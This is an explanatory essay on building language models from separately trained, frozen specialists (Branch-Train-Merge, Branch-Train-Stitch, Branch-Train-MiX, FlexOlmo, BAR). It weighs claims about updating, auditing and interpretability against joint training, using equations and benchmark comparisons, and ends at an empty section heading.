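# Are language models built from frozen specialists easier to update, audit and interpret?

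## How a language model can be assembled from separately trained specialists

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, or piece of text, from the tokens before it. Its weights, or parameters, are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Developers usually use joint training, also called monolithic training, in which a single network learns from web pages, code, mathematics and all other data, so all of the data affects the same weights.

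Another way to build a general model is to start from one general network, the seed model, make several copies, and train each copy further on a single domain such as code or news. Developers then join these specialists into one composed model with a combining component, which is usually small. In many designs, it is the only part that still changes at this stage. The specialists stay frozen, meaning their weights no longer change. Supporters expect a model built this way to be easier to update, audit and interpret than a jointly trained one.

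### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Between layers, a list of numbers called the hidden state represents each token. *BTS* (Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) trained a seed model with 2.7 billion parameters, 20 layers and 3,072 numbers in each hidden state.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention mixes information between positions in the text, so that the hidden state for "bank" comes to depend on whether "river" appeared earlier. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's hidden state separately. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the two steps in roughly this form:

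$$H = X + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(X)), \qquad Y = H + \text{FFN}(\text{LN}(H))$$

Here $X$ holds the hidden states entering the layer, $Y$ holds those leaving it, FFN is the feed-forward block, and LN rescales the numbers to a standard range. The plus signs mean that each block adds a correction to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so later blocks work on the sum of all earlier contributions.

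### Specialists and forgetting

Training a model further on one subject makes it better at that subject and often worse at others. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) copied Llama-2 7B, a general model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and trained one copy on 201 billion tokens of mathematical data. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 14.7 to 39.5, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 37.1. The TriviaQA score of a copy trained on code fell further, to 29.9.

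This loss of earlier abilities is catastrophic forgetting, and it supplies much of the motive for keeping specialists apart. It is not inevitable, though. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, treat forgetting as a change in a model's outputs on its earlier data, and they add a penalty for such changes to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

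The first term measures error on the new data. The second, in its most effective version, measures how much the model's predictions on old text have changed, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The model can generate a substitute for the old text, so the original training set isn't needed. When Marek and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the penalty prevented almost all of the decline in its performance on general tests.

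It worked less well when the network had no spare capacity. A model of 6 million parameters that had already seen 100 billion tokens could not learn more Spanish without losing some of its English. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) reports encouraging results at more practical sizes. It describes clinical models whose weights were merged after continued training. In all eight combinations of model family and size, the result matched or beat the source model's average on general tests in German. Forgetting is therefore a reason to avoid careless further training, but on its own it is a weak argument for keeping specialists permanently separate.

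Freezing a model's weights does not always prevent forgetting either. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train with fewer resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter, that adjusts their effect. When Marek and colleagues tested LoRA on a model with 205 million parameters, the model learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old than it did with ordinary training.

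### The mixture of experts

Several methods of joining specialists are based on the mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE layer contains several parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) developed this sparse version to give a network many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

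A router chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $P$ that has one row per expert, which gives each expert a score: $g = Ph$. It keeps the $k$ highest scores, discards the rest, and turns scores into positive weights, usually with the softmax function. The layer's output is the weighted sum

$$\text{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e \, \text{FFN}_e(h)$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen experts and $s_e$ is the weight, or gate, of expert $e$. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $k$ is 2. The first two go through. A softmax over their scores gives gates of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 73% of the first expert's result plus 27% of the second's. The other two do no work for this token. (Some designs apply the softmax before the cut, which gives slightly different gates.) The router chooses afresh in every MoE layer and for every token.

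In a standard MoE, the router and the experts learn together from the same data, and nobody assigns an expert a subject. Text from different domains tends to activate different sets of experts, but the pattern is hard to interpret. When Wang and colleagues compared different models answering the same question, the overlap in expert use was about 60%, no higher than for different questions. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that standard experts specialise in low-level patterns such as prepositions and punctuation. Developers therefore know less about what a standard expert does than about a specialist's domain, which they set by choosing its data.

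### Ways of joining specialists

*A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) classifies dozens of methods, for instance by whether the system picks a specialist for each token, each query or each task. To assess the claims about updating, auditing and interpreting, it is more useful to ask what stays frozen and where the parts exchange information.

The simplest method is to **average the corresponding weights** of several models into one, called a *model soup*, which takes no more compute to run than a single model. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term for models trained on the same task with different settings, which are easier to combine this way than specialists in different domains.

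Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why the models need a common origin. Two networks that start from different random weights can store equivalent features in different places, so that averaging mixes unrelated numbers. Copies of one seed model begin aligned, and they also lie closer together. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, the error of their average exceeds the average of their errors by at most

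$$\frac{L}{8}\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_2 \rVert^2$$

provided that both models have finished training and that the error changes smoothly, with $L$ as a limit on its curvature. The guarantee weakens with the square of the distance, and long specialist training increases the distance. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, saw how badly this can go. Averaging specialists after light further training gave an overall score of 36.9, against 31.3 for the initial model. When the specialists had also gone through a large additional round of training on their own domains, the average scored 6.5.

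**Averaging predictions.** Branch-Train-Merge (BTM), from Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, keeps every specialist whole and combines only their probabilities for the next token:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_j p_j(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, p(D = j \mid x_{<t})$$

The first factor is specialist $j$'s prediction. The second is the estimated probability that the text belongs to domain $j$, which rises when specialist $j$ has predicted the preceding text better than the other specialists have. BTM can also average the specialists' weights when reducing the compute needed to run the model matters more than quality.

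The main drawback of averaging predictions is that every specialist in the mix must process the text. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra computation helps, using ten LoRA adapters for the 2.8-billion-parameter model Phi-2 and a test set of 256 tasks. Averaging predictions beat averaging weights. Mixing the adapters' weights differently for each input did better still, and avoided running every adapted model in full. Small adapters change the shared base model less than full retraining does, so this ranking may not hold for the larger systems.

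A router can also read the prompt and pick one specialist to write the entire answer. Zhang and colleagues built such a router with only about 15,000 trained parameters. This method uses only one specialist even when a question needs two.

**Stitching.** Branch-Train-Stitch (BTS), proposed by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the seed model and all the specialists frozen, runs them side by side, and trains stitch layers that pass hidden states between them. With three specialists, the composed model has 11 billion parameters, of which 264 million are in the stitch layers. The drawback, as Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang (2025) point out in *MixtureKit*, is that memory must hold every specialist in full. A related design in *AI Mindmeld* (2026) trains a connector between a frozen language model and one frozen specialist.

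**Joining feed-forward blocks.** The remaining methods build an MoE in which each expert is a feed-forward block from one specialist. The experts share attention and other layers, and the methods differ in how they handle these shared layers.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shared layers frozen from the start. Each data owner trains only a feed-forward block and a matching row of the router, and the pieces can be combined without further training. BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), by Morrison and colleagues, unfreezes the shared layers in stages while each specialist trains, averages the diverging versions of those layers, and then trains only the router. Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, retrains the most after merging. It averages everything outside the feed-forward blocks, then retrains the entire combined model on data from all the domains.

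| Method | Specialists after joining | What still trains | Where the parts meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup | Merged into one set of weights | Nothing | No separate parts remain |
| BTM (averaged predictions) | Whole and frozen | Nothing | At the final prediction |
| Whole-prompt routing | Whole and frozen | A router | Nowhere: one model answers |
| BTS | Whole and frozen | Stitch layers | At several points between layers |
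| FlexOlmo | Frozen blocks over frozen shared layers | Nothing, or the router | In every layer |
| BAR | Frozen blocks over averaged shared layers | The router | In every layer |
| BTX | Blocks that change again | Everything | In every layer |

The last two rows differ more in how the model is trained than in its architecture. Chamma and colleagues note that a developer can join models as BTX does and then train only the routers, which takes less compute but makes the combined model slightly less accurate.

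### What the three claims mean

Updating a model means changing one ability with little compute and without harming the others. A test must measure the model's scores in the target domain and in all other domains, as well as the total compute used, including any retraining of the component that combines the specialists. Morrison and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the compute needed to add domains grows linearly with separate specialists and quadratically with joint retraining. This follows if a joint model must train again on all its domain data each time a domain is added. Ten domains of equal size, added one at a time, then require 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds of domain training instead of ten. The comparison assumes full retraining, so the gap would be smaller for a single network that can learn new material without forgetting.

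Auditing a model means establishing what data it depends on and how it will behave. Li and colleagues guarantee that removing a specialist stops the data it was trained on from influencing any prediction. This allows opt-out, the withdrawal of a dataset after training. The guarantee holds only if the seed model never saw the same data, because every specialist inherits what the seed model learned. Behaviour needs separate evidence, since an auditor who has tested each specialist alone must still show that the results predict what the composed model does.

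**To interpret** a model is to explain why it gave a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a user can follow a BTS model's decisions by looking at which specialists are active at each token. A large gate for the mathematics specialist shows that its output received a large weight, but an explanation must also support a prediction, such as how the answer would change if someone closed that gate.

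All three claims assume that a frozen specialist still computes what it did when its developers trained and tested it. Freezing guarantees only that the specialist's weights, the numbers stored inside it, stay the same. Functional independence is a stronger property because it requires the specialist to compute the same thing whether or not other parts are attached.

*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) describes one way a specialist's effect can change while its weights stay frozen. Each LoRA adapter is trained to add its correction at full strength, so a router that blends several adapters at fractional strength changes the effect of each. The paper proposes applying exactly one adapter per token, at full strength. BTM avoids the problem because its specialists receive only text from one another. In BTS and FlexOlmo, a specialist's frozen layers can receive hidden states that other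 specialists have already altered.

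## The case for leaving the specialists untouched

The argument for frozen specialists borrows from software development. Programmers improve a shared program a little at a time, but developers usually leave a released language model as it is until a better one replaces it. *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, 2021) compares the two practices. If Python had stayed as it was at its first release, it would lack sets, Unicode and thousands of bug fixes, most of which came from a scattered community of developers. Language models had not been improved this way, even though users had downloaded one of them, BERT, tens of millions of times. Training a replacement was expensive (Raffel cites an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3), so small teams at rich companies made most of the models that everyone else used.

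Raffel wanted a large community to maintain a model by sending in patches, as programmers do. Ordinary training makes this awkward because it changes every weight at every step. A patch is then as big as the model, and two contributors who train separately change the same numbers in different ways. Raffel suggested the mixture of experts as one remedy. A contributor could add, remove or update one expert while everything else stayed fixed, and updates to different experts would not conflict. In an example Raffel imagined, a university trains a modest model, two other institutions improve it at the same time without coordinating, and the maintainers merge both improvements into version 1.0.1.

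Keeping a model's parts separate prevents changes from conflicting, but developers still have to check whether each change works. Raffel proposed testing the whole model on a suite of tasks after each patch. In *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, a later version of the argument published in Communications of the ACM, Raffel added that testers can judge whether a model is acceptable for some purpose, but not whether it is correct. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023) built the record-keeping part of the plan with *Git-Theta*, an extension that lets the version-control program Git manage changes to a model.

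### From shared layers to separate models

The first large experiment of this kind came out four months before Raffel's essay. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced each feed-forward block of a transformer with eight, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. During training, each document passed through the blocks for its source, while all eight sources shared the attention layers. For text of unknown origin, the model estimated the source from the preceding words and mixed the blocks' outputs accordingly.

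To add a domain, the researchers copied the closest existing block and trained only the copy. They argued that this makes forgetting "impossible", because nothing in the original model changes. They tested this by adding eight blocks for eight new domains and measuring perplexity, a score for prediction error on which lower is better. (A model that always spread its probability evenly over 13 tokens, one of them correct, would score 13.) In their largest model, perplexity fell from 17.0 to 12.5 on the new domains and stayed at 13.4 on the original eight. The result on the original domains matters more than the argument about forgetting, because the new blocks took some of the mixture's weight on old text and could have made predictions there worse, even with the old blocks frozen. The measurement shows that they did no harm on average.

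Gururangan and colleagues also proposed switching off a block if its training data turns out to be unwanted, such as hate speech. They warned that this doesn't guarantee that the model forgets that data, because the shared attention layers have learned from every domain.

Li and colleagues, several of whom had worked on DEMix, avoided this difficulty a year later with BTM, whose specialists are whole models that share no weights after the seed phase. BTM also predicted text better. With equal numbers of training updates, the largest jointly trained model had an average perplexity of 16.3 over 16 domains, against 15.6 for DEMix and 14.6 for BTM. Part of that gain could have come from averaging several models, so Li and colleagues also trained an equal number of models on random slices of the same data. They found that the gain depended on dividing the data by domain. At the smallest size,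 the models trained on random slices scored 24.7, worse than the joint model's 22.5, while the domain specialists scored 19.8.

To test continual learning, they trained 64 specialists in four batches, starting each new one from a weighted average of the existing specialists most relevant to it. Training the whole set took 2,565 GPU-hours, while a joint model with 1.3 billion parameters took 6,144 to reach similar perplexity. These figures cover training only, and the 64 specialists together have 22.4 billion parameters. Scores on earlier domains never got worse as they added specialists, whereas the joint model did worse on each domain, on average, as the number of domains grew.

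Li and colleagues hoped that groups with unequal resources would assemble "community-authored" models this way, since each specialist in the 64-domain experiment needed only four GPUs. Their hope is close to Raffel's vision, and they thank Raffel for feedback.

How accountable these models can be depends on how well the domains divide the data. Both teams defined a domain by where a document came from, which is easy to record but doesn't separate content cleanly. When Gururangan and colleagues ran Reddit comments through their model, it assigned them about 80% to the Reddit block, 11% to general web text and 8% to news. Li and colleagues concede that such labels are too coarse to locate toxic language in text collected from the internet. A developer can remove the specialist that learned from hate speech only if someone has already sorted the hate speech into a single specialist's training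 data.

### Microsoft's programme

In *Toward modular models*, Microsoft Research gathered these arguments into a research programme and extended them. If a module turns out to have been trained on personal, copyrighted or biased data, developers could remove or retrain that module alone. They could add new abilities as other people's specialists became available. A hospital could contribute a specialist without showing anyone its records. Reuse would also help people with little data of their own. For example, an agent that books flights on an unfamiliar website could reuse navigation and booking skills from specialists that others had trained. Microsoft Research says only that modular AI "may" do these things, and that substantial research is still needed to find out whether it can.

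In *Getting Modular with Language Models*, Microsoft researcher Alessandro Sordoni describes a working example that starts from the small model Phi-2 and a library of LoRA adapters, each trained separately on one of 256 tasks. The router that chooses among the adapters needs none of their training data. It uses each adapter's weights to calculate the direction in which a hidden state must point for the adapter to affect it most. At every layer and for every token, it compares the current hidden state with these directions and picks the adapters that match best. A new adapter can therefore be added to the router using only that adapter's weights.

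Phi-2 alone averaged about 64 on ten tests, and training it on all the task data together raised the average to about 65.5. The separately trained adapters did well enough to surprise the team. A version that grouped similar tasks and trained one adapter per group did even better, but it gave up some privacy because tasks in a group must share their data. Sordoni made only a modest claim about interpretability, that checking which adapter the router chose gives a user "a little bit of a sense" of the abilities a question needs.

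Microsoft Research says the benefits it lists depend on nobody having to share the specialists' training data. Some methods don't meet this condition because they train the combining component on that data. Yadav and colleagues, including Raffel and Sordoni, explain in a survey from the same collaboration that once the data is in one place, the only remaining benefit is reusing the computation already spent on the specialists. Researchers then have to compare these methods with joint training on all the data. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that very few of the methods they cover are in practical use, and they leave open how the maintainers of a shared system would spot a specialist from someone who wanted to damage it.

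### How Branch-Train-Stitch works

BTS comes from Zhang and colleagues at Meta and the University of Oxford, including Gururangan and Lewis from the DEMix and BTM teams. They state the supporters' claims most explicitly. In BTM, the specialists share nothing until each has finished its prediction. Zhang and colleagues wanted to fix this weakness without retraining the specialists, which BTX does.

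Zhang and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter seed model on 15 trillion tokens of general text and made three copies. The common origin should help, as with averaging weights, because a hidden state from one copy has at least roughly the same meaning in another.

Combining models looks harder when they don't share a common origin. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used a small trained converter to join the early layers of one frozen model to the later layers of another with a different architecture. The two models had the same tokenizer, number of layers and hidden-state length. The combinations could answer questions, but none matched the more accurate of the two original models, and they were much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Because the converter had been trained to reproduce hidden states rather than predict text, this isn't a clean test of the effect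 of common origin.

One copy was trained on code, one on mathematics and one on mostly non-English text. Each was trained on 200 billion tokens and lost some of what it had learned outside its domain.

The seed also stays in the composed model as the hub. A stitch layer inserted after every fifth of the 20 layers passes hidden states between the hub and the specialists. The specialists have no direct links to one another.

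There are two kinds of stitch layer. An experts-into-hub layer updates the hub's hidden state $h_0$ using the states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of the $n$ specialists:

$$g = \text{softmax}(W_{\text{gate}}\, h_0), \qquad \tilde{h}_0 = g_0 * h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i * (W_i h_i)$$

The matrix $W_i$ is a projection, which translates specialist $i$'s state into the hub's terms. The hub has a gate of its own, $g_0$, beside those of the specialists. Because softmax makes the gates add up to 1, one model can gain weight only if others lose it. (During training, the gate scores also pass through dropout, which randomly sets some of them to zero.)

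Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers. The hub's state is (1, 0), the projected mathematics state is (0, 2) and the projected code state is (1, 1), with gates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The new hub state is

$$0.1\,(1, 0) + 0.8\,(0, 2) + 0.1\,(1, 1) = (0.2,\ 1.7)$$

The hub continues from a state that comes mostly from the mathematics specialist. The example is simplified, because in BTS every position in the hidden state has its own set of gates. Each token therefore has 3,072 sets, and the mathematics specialist can dominate some positions while the code specialist dominates others.

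A hub-into-experts layer works in the other direction:

$$g = \text{sigmoid}(W_{\text{gate}}\, h_0), \qquad \tilde{h}_i = (1 - g_i) * h_i + g_i * (W_i h_0)$$

Here the sigmoid function gives each specialist its own gate between 0 and 1, and the gates don't have to sum to a fixed total. Suppose the mathematics specialist's state is (0, 4), the projected hub state is (2, 0) and the gate is 0.25. The specialist then continues from (0.5, 3), and the hub's state doesn't change.

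The two kinds of stitch layer alternate, and the last must be experts-into-hub because the hub produces the final prediction. With four stitch layers, the hub sends its state to the specialists after layer 5, collects theirs after layer 10, sends again after layer 15 and collects again after layer 20. The hub can thus pass information from the code specialist's first ten layers to the mathematics specialist's last five, although those frozen layers were not trained on such a mixture.

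Training only the stitch layers took 15 billion tokens, with 15% from each of the three specialists' domains and 55% from the seed's general data. The four stitch layers have 264 million parameters in total. Each layer has seven square matrices, made up of three projections and one gate matrix each for the hub and the three specialists. Hidden states have 3,072 numbers, so each of the 28 matrices has about 9.4 million entries.

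### How well the stitched model performs

Zhang and colleagues compared BTS with other ways of joining the same specialists, using eight benchmarks. The other methods included BTX with soft routing, in which all the feed-forward blocks process every token, and BAM, a related method that also keeps a separate attention block from each model. Both retrain the whole merged network, and they received the same 15 billion tokens as BTS. The table shows three of the benchmarks and the average of all eight. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs.

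| Model | Parameters trained when joining | MMLU | HumanEval | GSM8K | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | – | 28.4 | 20.7 | 10.5 | 24.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | – | 36.3 | 16.5 | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| BTM | None | 30.6 | 23.8 | 12.7 | 26.9 |
| BTX, soft routing | 7.2 billion | 34.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| BAM | 8.4 billion | 35.2 | 22.6 | 20.3 | 27.8 |
| BTS | 264 million | 35.8 | 22.0 | 20.2 | 28.1 |

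BTS has the best average, but it leads BAM by only 0.3 points, and Zhang and colleagues give a single score per test with no margin of error. I would call BTS and full retraining tied. Even a tie supports leaving the specialists untouched, since BTS trained about 3% as many parameters as BAM.

BTS's lead over BTM is larger, and it comes almost entirely from two tests. BTS is 5.2 points ahead on MMLU and 7.5 ahead on GSM8K, while BTM is slightly better on HumanEval, both translation tests and a set of reasoning problems. MMLU and GSM8K are also the tests on which the mathematics specialist is furthest ahead of the seed. BTM had the same specialist but made little use of it on those tests. The stitch layers seem to have learned when to rely on the specialist, which BTM did not determine from its simple estimate of the domain.

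Zhang and colleagues also point out that BTS beats the specialists on two of the six tests in the specialists' own domains, by 32.2 to 32.0 in programming and by 10.6 to 10.1 in competition mathematics. It falls behind them on the other four, by 3 points on HumanEval and by 1 point or less on the rest.

Keeping the specialists frozen seems to lower performance only slightly. BAM offers a fairly direct comparison, because Zhang and colleagues also built a version that leaves the specialists' weights alone and trains small connecting matrices. It averaged 27.3, half a point below the version that retrained everything. Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*, found a similar gap in another design. They attached separately trained mathematics and code modules to a frozen general model and measured how often the result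 predicted the next token correctly. It averaged 64.33% when the modules stayed frozen during the joining stage and 64.93% when they could change. Ordinary retraining of the whole general model on both domains gave 64.34%. But two new modules that learned from both domains together, with no separate training beforehand, scored 64.58%, so the separate training stage gave the frozen version no accuracy advantage.

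The BTS comparison has no equivalent of that last model. Zhang and colleagues did not train the seed further on a mixture of code, mathematics and other languages, with the 600 billion tokens that the specialists received. Their results rank ways of joining existing specialists, but do not show whether training the specialists separately was a good idea.

### Adding and removing a specialist

The claims about maintenance rest on less evidence. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that developers can easily remove specialists from a BTS model and can add new ones "with only a small amount of training", but they report no experiment that does either after stitching. In the closest test, they stitched a Russian specialist to the mathematics one, but this was a new pair with its own stitch layers, not an addition to a working model. They also say that one domain can be improved independently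 of the others, but they did not test this by upgrading a specialist.

According to their description of the method, the stitch layers need retraining after any such change, a condition that the abstract leaves vague. This follows from the equations, because a fourth specialist would need a projection and a gate matrix in each of the four stitch layers, about 75 million untrained parameters in total. The softmax would also normalize the new gates together with the old ones, so adding the specialist would change how much weight every other model receives.

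Removing a specialist is no simpler. In the worked example, removing the mathematics specialist and reapplying the softmax to the remaining scores raises the gates of the hub and the code specialist from 0.1 to 0.5 each. This changes the new hub state from (0.2, 1.7) to (1, 0.5). Training did not prepare the hub's later layers for that state, so only a test could show whether they would still work properly.

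Retraining the stitch layers should still take much less compute than training a specialist. If it took the full 15 billion tokens again, that would be 7.5% of the tokens that one specialist received, although each token would have to pass through every model. Testing may take more work than the retraining itself. The stitch layers serve all the domains, so retraining them to fit a better code specialist also changes how the model does mathematics. Raffel's requirement that maintainers test the whole model after each patch therefore applies in full to BTS.

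The retraining also needs data. The original stitching mixture drew on all three specialist domains, so BTS as tested does not meet Microsoft Research's condition that contributors can keep their data to themselves. If a data owner handed over only a finished specialist, the maintainers would have to find substitute text in the same domain, and Zhang and colleagues did not examine how well that would work.

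Zhang and colleagues support the claim of interpretability with plots of the gates on sample prompts. They also argue that methods with frozen specialists are more interpretable because they train few parameters. This second argument is weak, because the number of parameters trained in the last stage affects the resources that stage needs, but knowing it does little to help a user understand why an 11-billion-parameter model gave a particular answer.

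Later papers repeat the claim about adding and removing specialists more often than they test it on BTS. Chamma and colleagues released an open implementation and describe BTS as a "plug-in" format for new specialists, but the benchmark results they highlight come from a BTX model. Morrison and colleagues do add and upgrade specialists, but they do so in BAR, which has a different design.

*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) shows what the missing experiment could look like. Its specialists are soft prompts, short sequences of trained numbers placed before the input to a frozen model. The experiment adds four soft prompts one at a time and then removes each in turn, keeping all the weights and prompts fixed. Adding the code prompt lowered the score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, from 66.71 to 64.58, and adding the mathematics prompt then raised it to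 68.42. Removing the mathematics prompt from the full set lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science questions by 6.54 points but raised the score on a programming test by 1.87.

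## The case for training everything together

The more that training on one domain improves performance in others, the more is lost by keeping domains separate, and some of these improvements are large. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2 7B on mathematical text, its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 12.8 to 25.0. Its score on MMLU's exam questions rose from 46.1 to 52.0, higher than that of their code or Wikipedia specialist. Joint training can give every domain this kind of benefit because all the data adjusts the same weights, whereas a frozen code specialist can't learn from a mathematics dataset added later.

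Training on code doesn't always improve mathematics, or the reverse. Training on code lowered Llama-2's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 14.7 to 12.0. The mathematics specialist that Zhang and colleagues trained, on different data, became worse at HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Joint training makes sharing between skills possible, but how much occurs depends on the data.

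A second argument is that human labels are a poor guide to what a network should separate. The mathematical data behind the rise in HumanEval scores contained some code. Zhang and colleagues found so much non-English text in their code data that they left the code specialist out of an experiment on Russian. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues joined their specialists, the router sent many tokens from GSM8K's school maths problems to the blocks from the code specialist and the original Llama-2. Harder competition problems relied more on the mathematics block. They suspect that the school problems need common sense and simple arithmetic more than mathematical training. In EMO, Wang, Bhagia and Min also criticise fixed domains.

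Weights that are free to change can also adapt to one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems in Russian, joining a Russian specialist to a mathematics specialist in several ways and training each combination on 2 billion tokens of Russian mathematics. BAM and BTX, which retrain everything, scored 18.4 and 17.6, while BTS, which keeps the specialists frozen, scored 16.0. The test has only 250 questions, so BAM's lead over BTS amounts to six answers. BTS beat both specialists (9.6 and 10.8) and a copy of the seed trained on the same Russian mathematics (14.0), so joining frozen specialists can combine their skills. But BAM's lead over BTS is much harder to attribute to chance on GSM8K, which is in English, where BAM scored 19.3 and BTS 13.3. The mathematics specialist alone scored 20.5.

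### Branch-Train-MiX

BTX trains specialists separately and then combines them into one model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They kept the original model as a fourth, general specialist. At each layer, they placed the four feed-forward blocks side by side, as in any mixture of experts, and added a router that sends each token to two of them.

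Sukhbaatar and colleagues averaged the attention layers and everything else outside the feed-forward blocks, assuming that attention is less specialised than those blocks. The averaged attention layers had never been trained with any of the four blocks, and the router was new, so the team trained the whole network for another 80 billion tokens on data from all the domains.

Routers like this one have a known weakness. If the router ignores a block early in training, the block gets no training signal, stays poor and goes on being ignored. BTX counters this with load balancing, a penalty for uneven use:

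$$L_{\text{LB}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i\, p_i$$

$N$ is the number of blocks, $u_i$ is the average gate that block $i$ receives over a batch of text, and $p_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it before discarding the low-scoring blocks. If four blocks share the work equally, every $u_i$ and $p_i$ is ¼ and the penalty is $\alpha$. If one block does all the work, the penalty is $4\alpha$. Sukhbaatar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01.

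In a shorter trial of 10 billion tokens, the router without this small term relied heavily on the mathematics block and hardly used the code block. When the term was added, the router used the code block most for both code and mathematics. Adding the term raised HumanEval from 19.5 to 27.4, lowered GSM8K from 34.6 to 29.8, and barely changed the average over five tests. A block's label names the data it learned from, so a developer can't use it to predict what work the block will do after joining.

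One result from the same trial favours frozen specialists. Freezing the four sets of feed-forward blocks during the last stage made almost no difference, with an average of 34.7 against 34.6. The specialists' blocks apparently didn't need to adapt to one another, at least over 10 billion tokens. The useful changes were in the router and the averaged layers.

The full-length experiment compared BTX with two kinds of joint training. One trains an ordinary dense Llama-2 7B on all the data together. The other, sparse upcycling, copies the seed model's feed-forward block four times, adds a router and trains the result on all the data. This produces a network of the same shape as BTX but without specialists.

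| Model | How it learned the new domains | Mathematics | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Not at all | 8.6 | 16.8 | 40.7 |
| Dense | Together | 18.3 | 25.8 | 44.5 |
| Sparse upcycling, same data | Together | 28.1 | 34.7 | 46.3 |
| Sparse upcycling, similar compute | Together | 28.2 | 30.7 | 47.3 |
| BTM | Apart | 21.5 | 36.6 | 43.4 |
| BTX | Apart, then together | 27.4 | 34.0 | 47.9 |

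BTX beats the dense model by 3.4 points, but it also has more parameters and uses about 11 billion of them per token, compared with the dense model's 7 billion. Sparse upcycling is the fairer comparison, and it came within 0.6 points of BTX with slightly more computing time (1,007 GPU-days against 926).

The main benefit of the separate stage was speed. Machines that train different specialists don't have to wait for one another, and a crash interrupts the training of only one specialist. BTX therefore processed 533 billion tokens, compared with 252 billion for sparse upcycling on a similar budget. That is a good reason to train specialists separately for a while, but not to keep them separate afterwards.

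### What separation costs in quality

FlexOlmo is the method with the strictest separation, since data owners train their blocks without sharing their data. Shi and colleagues compared it with an unrestricted MoE trained on the combined data. With four datasets (public web text, mathematics, educational text and code), FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. The unrestricted model averaged 46.3 with the same training compute, which covered only half the data, and 51.5 with twice the compute, which covered all of it.

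The right comparison depends on whether compute or data is scarce. For a developer with a fixed compute budget, FlexOlmo scores slightly higher than joint training. For one who wants the most from a fixed body of data, it scores 3.7 points lower, a gap that Shi and colleagues describe as slight. The gap is much larger on the programming tests, where FlexOlmo scored 17.3, against 22.2 for the joint model with equal compute and 27.0 for the one with double.

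Some of that loss comes from how the parts are joined. The code specialist scored 22.4 by itself, and BTM, which averages the predictions of whole specialists, scored 22.3. So separate training had produced the ability, but FlexOlmo's combined model didn't use all of it. These figures come from 100 questions per subtask, so differences of a point or two mean little.

BAR comes closer to joint training. Morrison and colleagues added mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a finished 7-billion-parameter model and compared the result with a single model retrained from an earlier stage on everything.

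| Category | BAR | Full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| Reasoning | 30.8 | 31.8 |
| Chat | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| Mathematics | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| Code | 49.9 | 59.6 |
| Tool use | 45.6 | 45.9 |
| Safety | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| Overall | 49.1 | 50.5 |

The overall gap is 1.4 points, but BAR loses almost 10 points on code and gains 3.6 on safety. Morrison and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the gain. Their training for mathematics and code ends with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that pass an automatic check. Safety has no such checkable data, so in a joint pipeline the later RL on mathematics and code can weaken what the model learned earlier about safety, whereas BAR keeps those stages separate.

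Neither team tested BTX as its inventors ran it. Shi and colleagues retrained their version on public data only, because their setting ruled out pooling the rest, and it averaged 40.0. Morrison and colleagues trained only the router in theirs, and it scored 46.7. Both results show that BTX performs worse without its final joint stage.

### What separation costs to run

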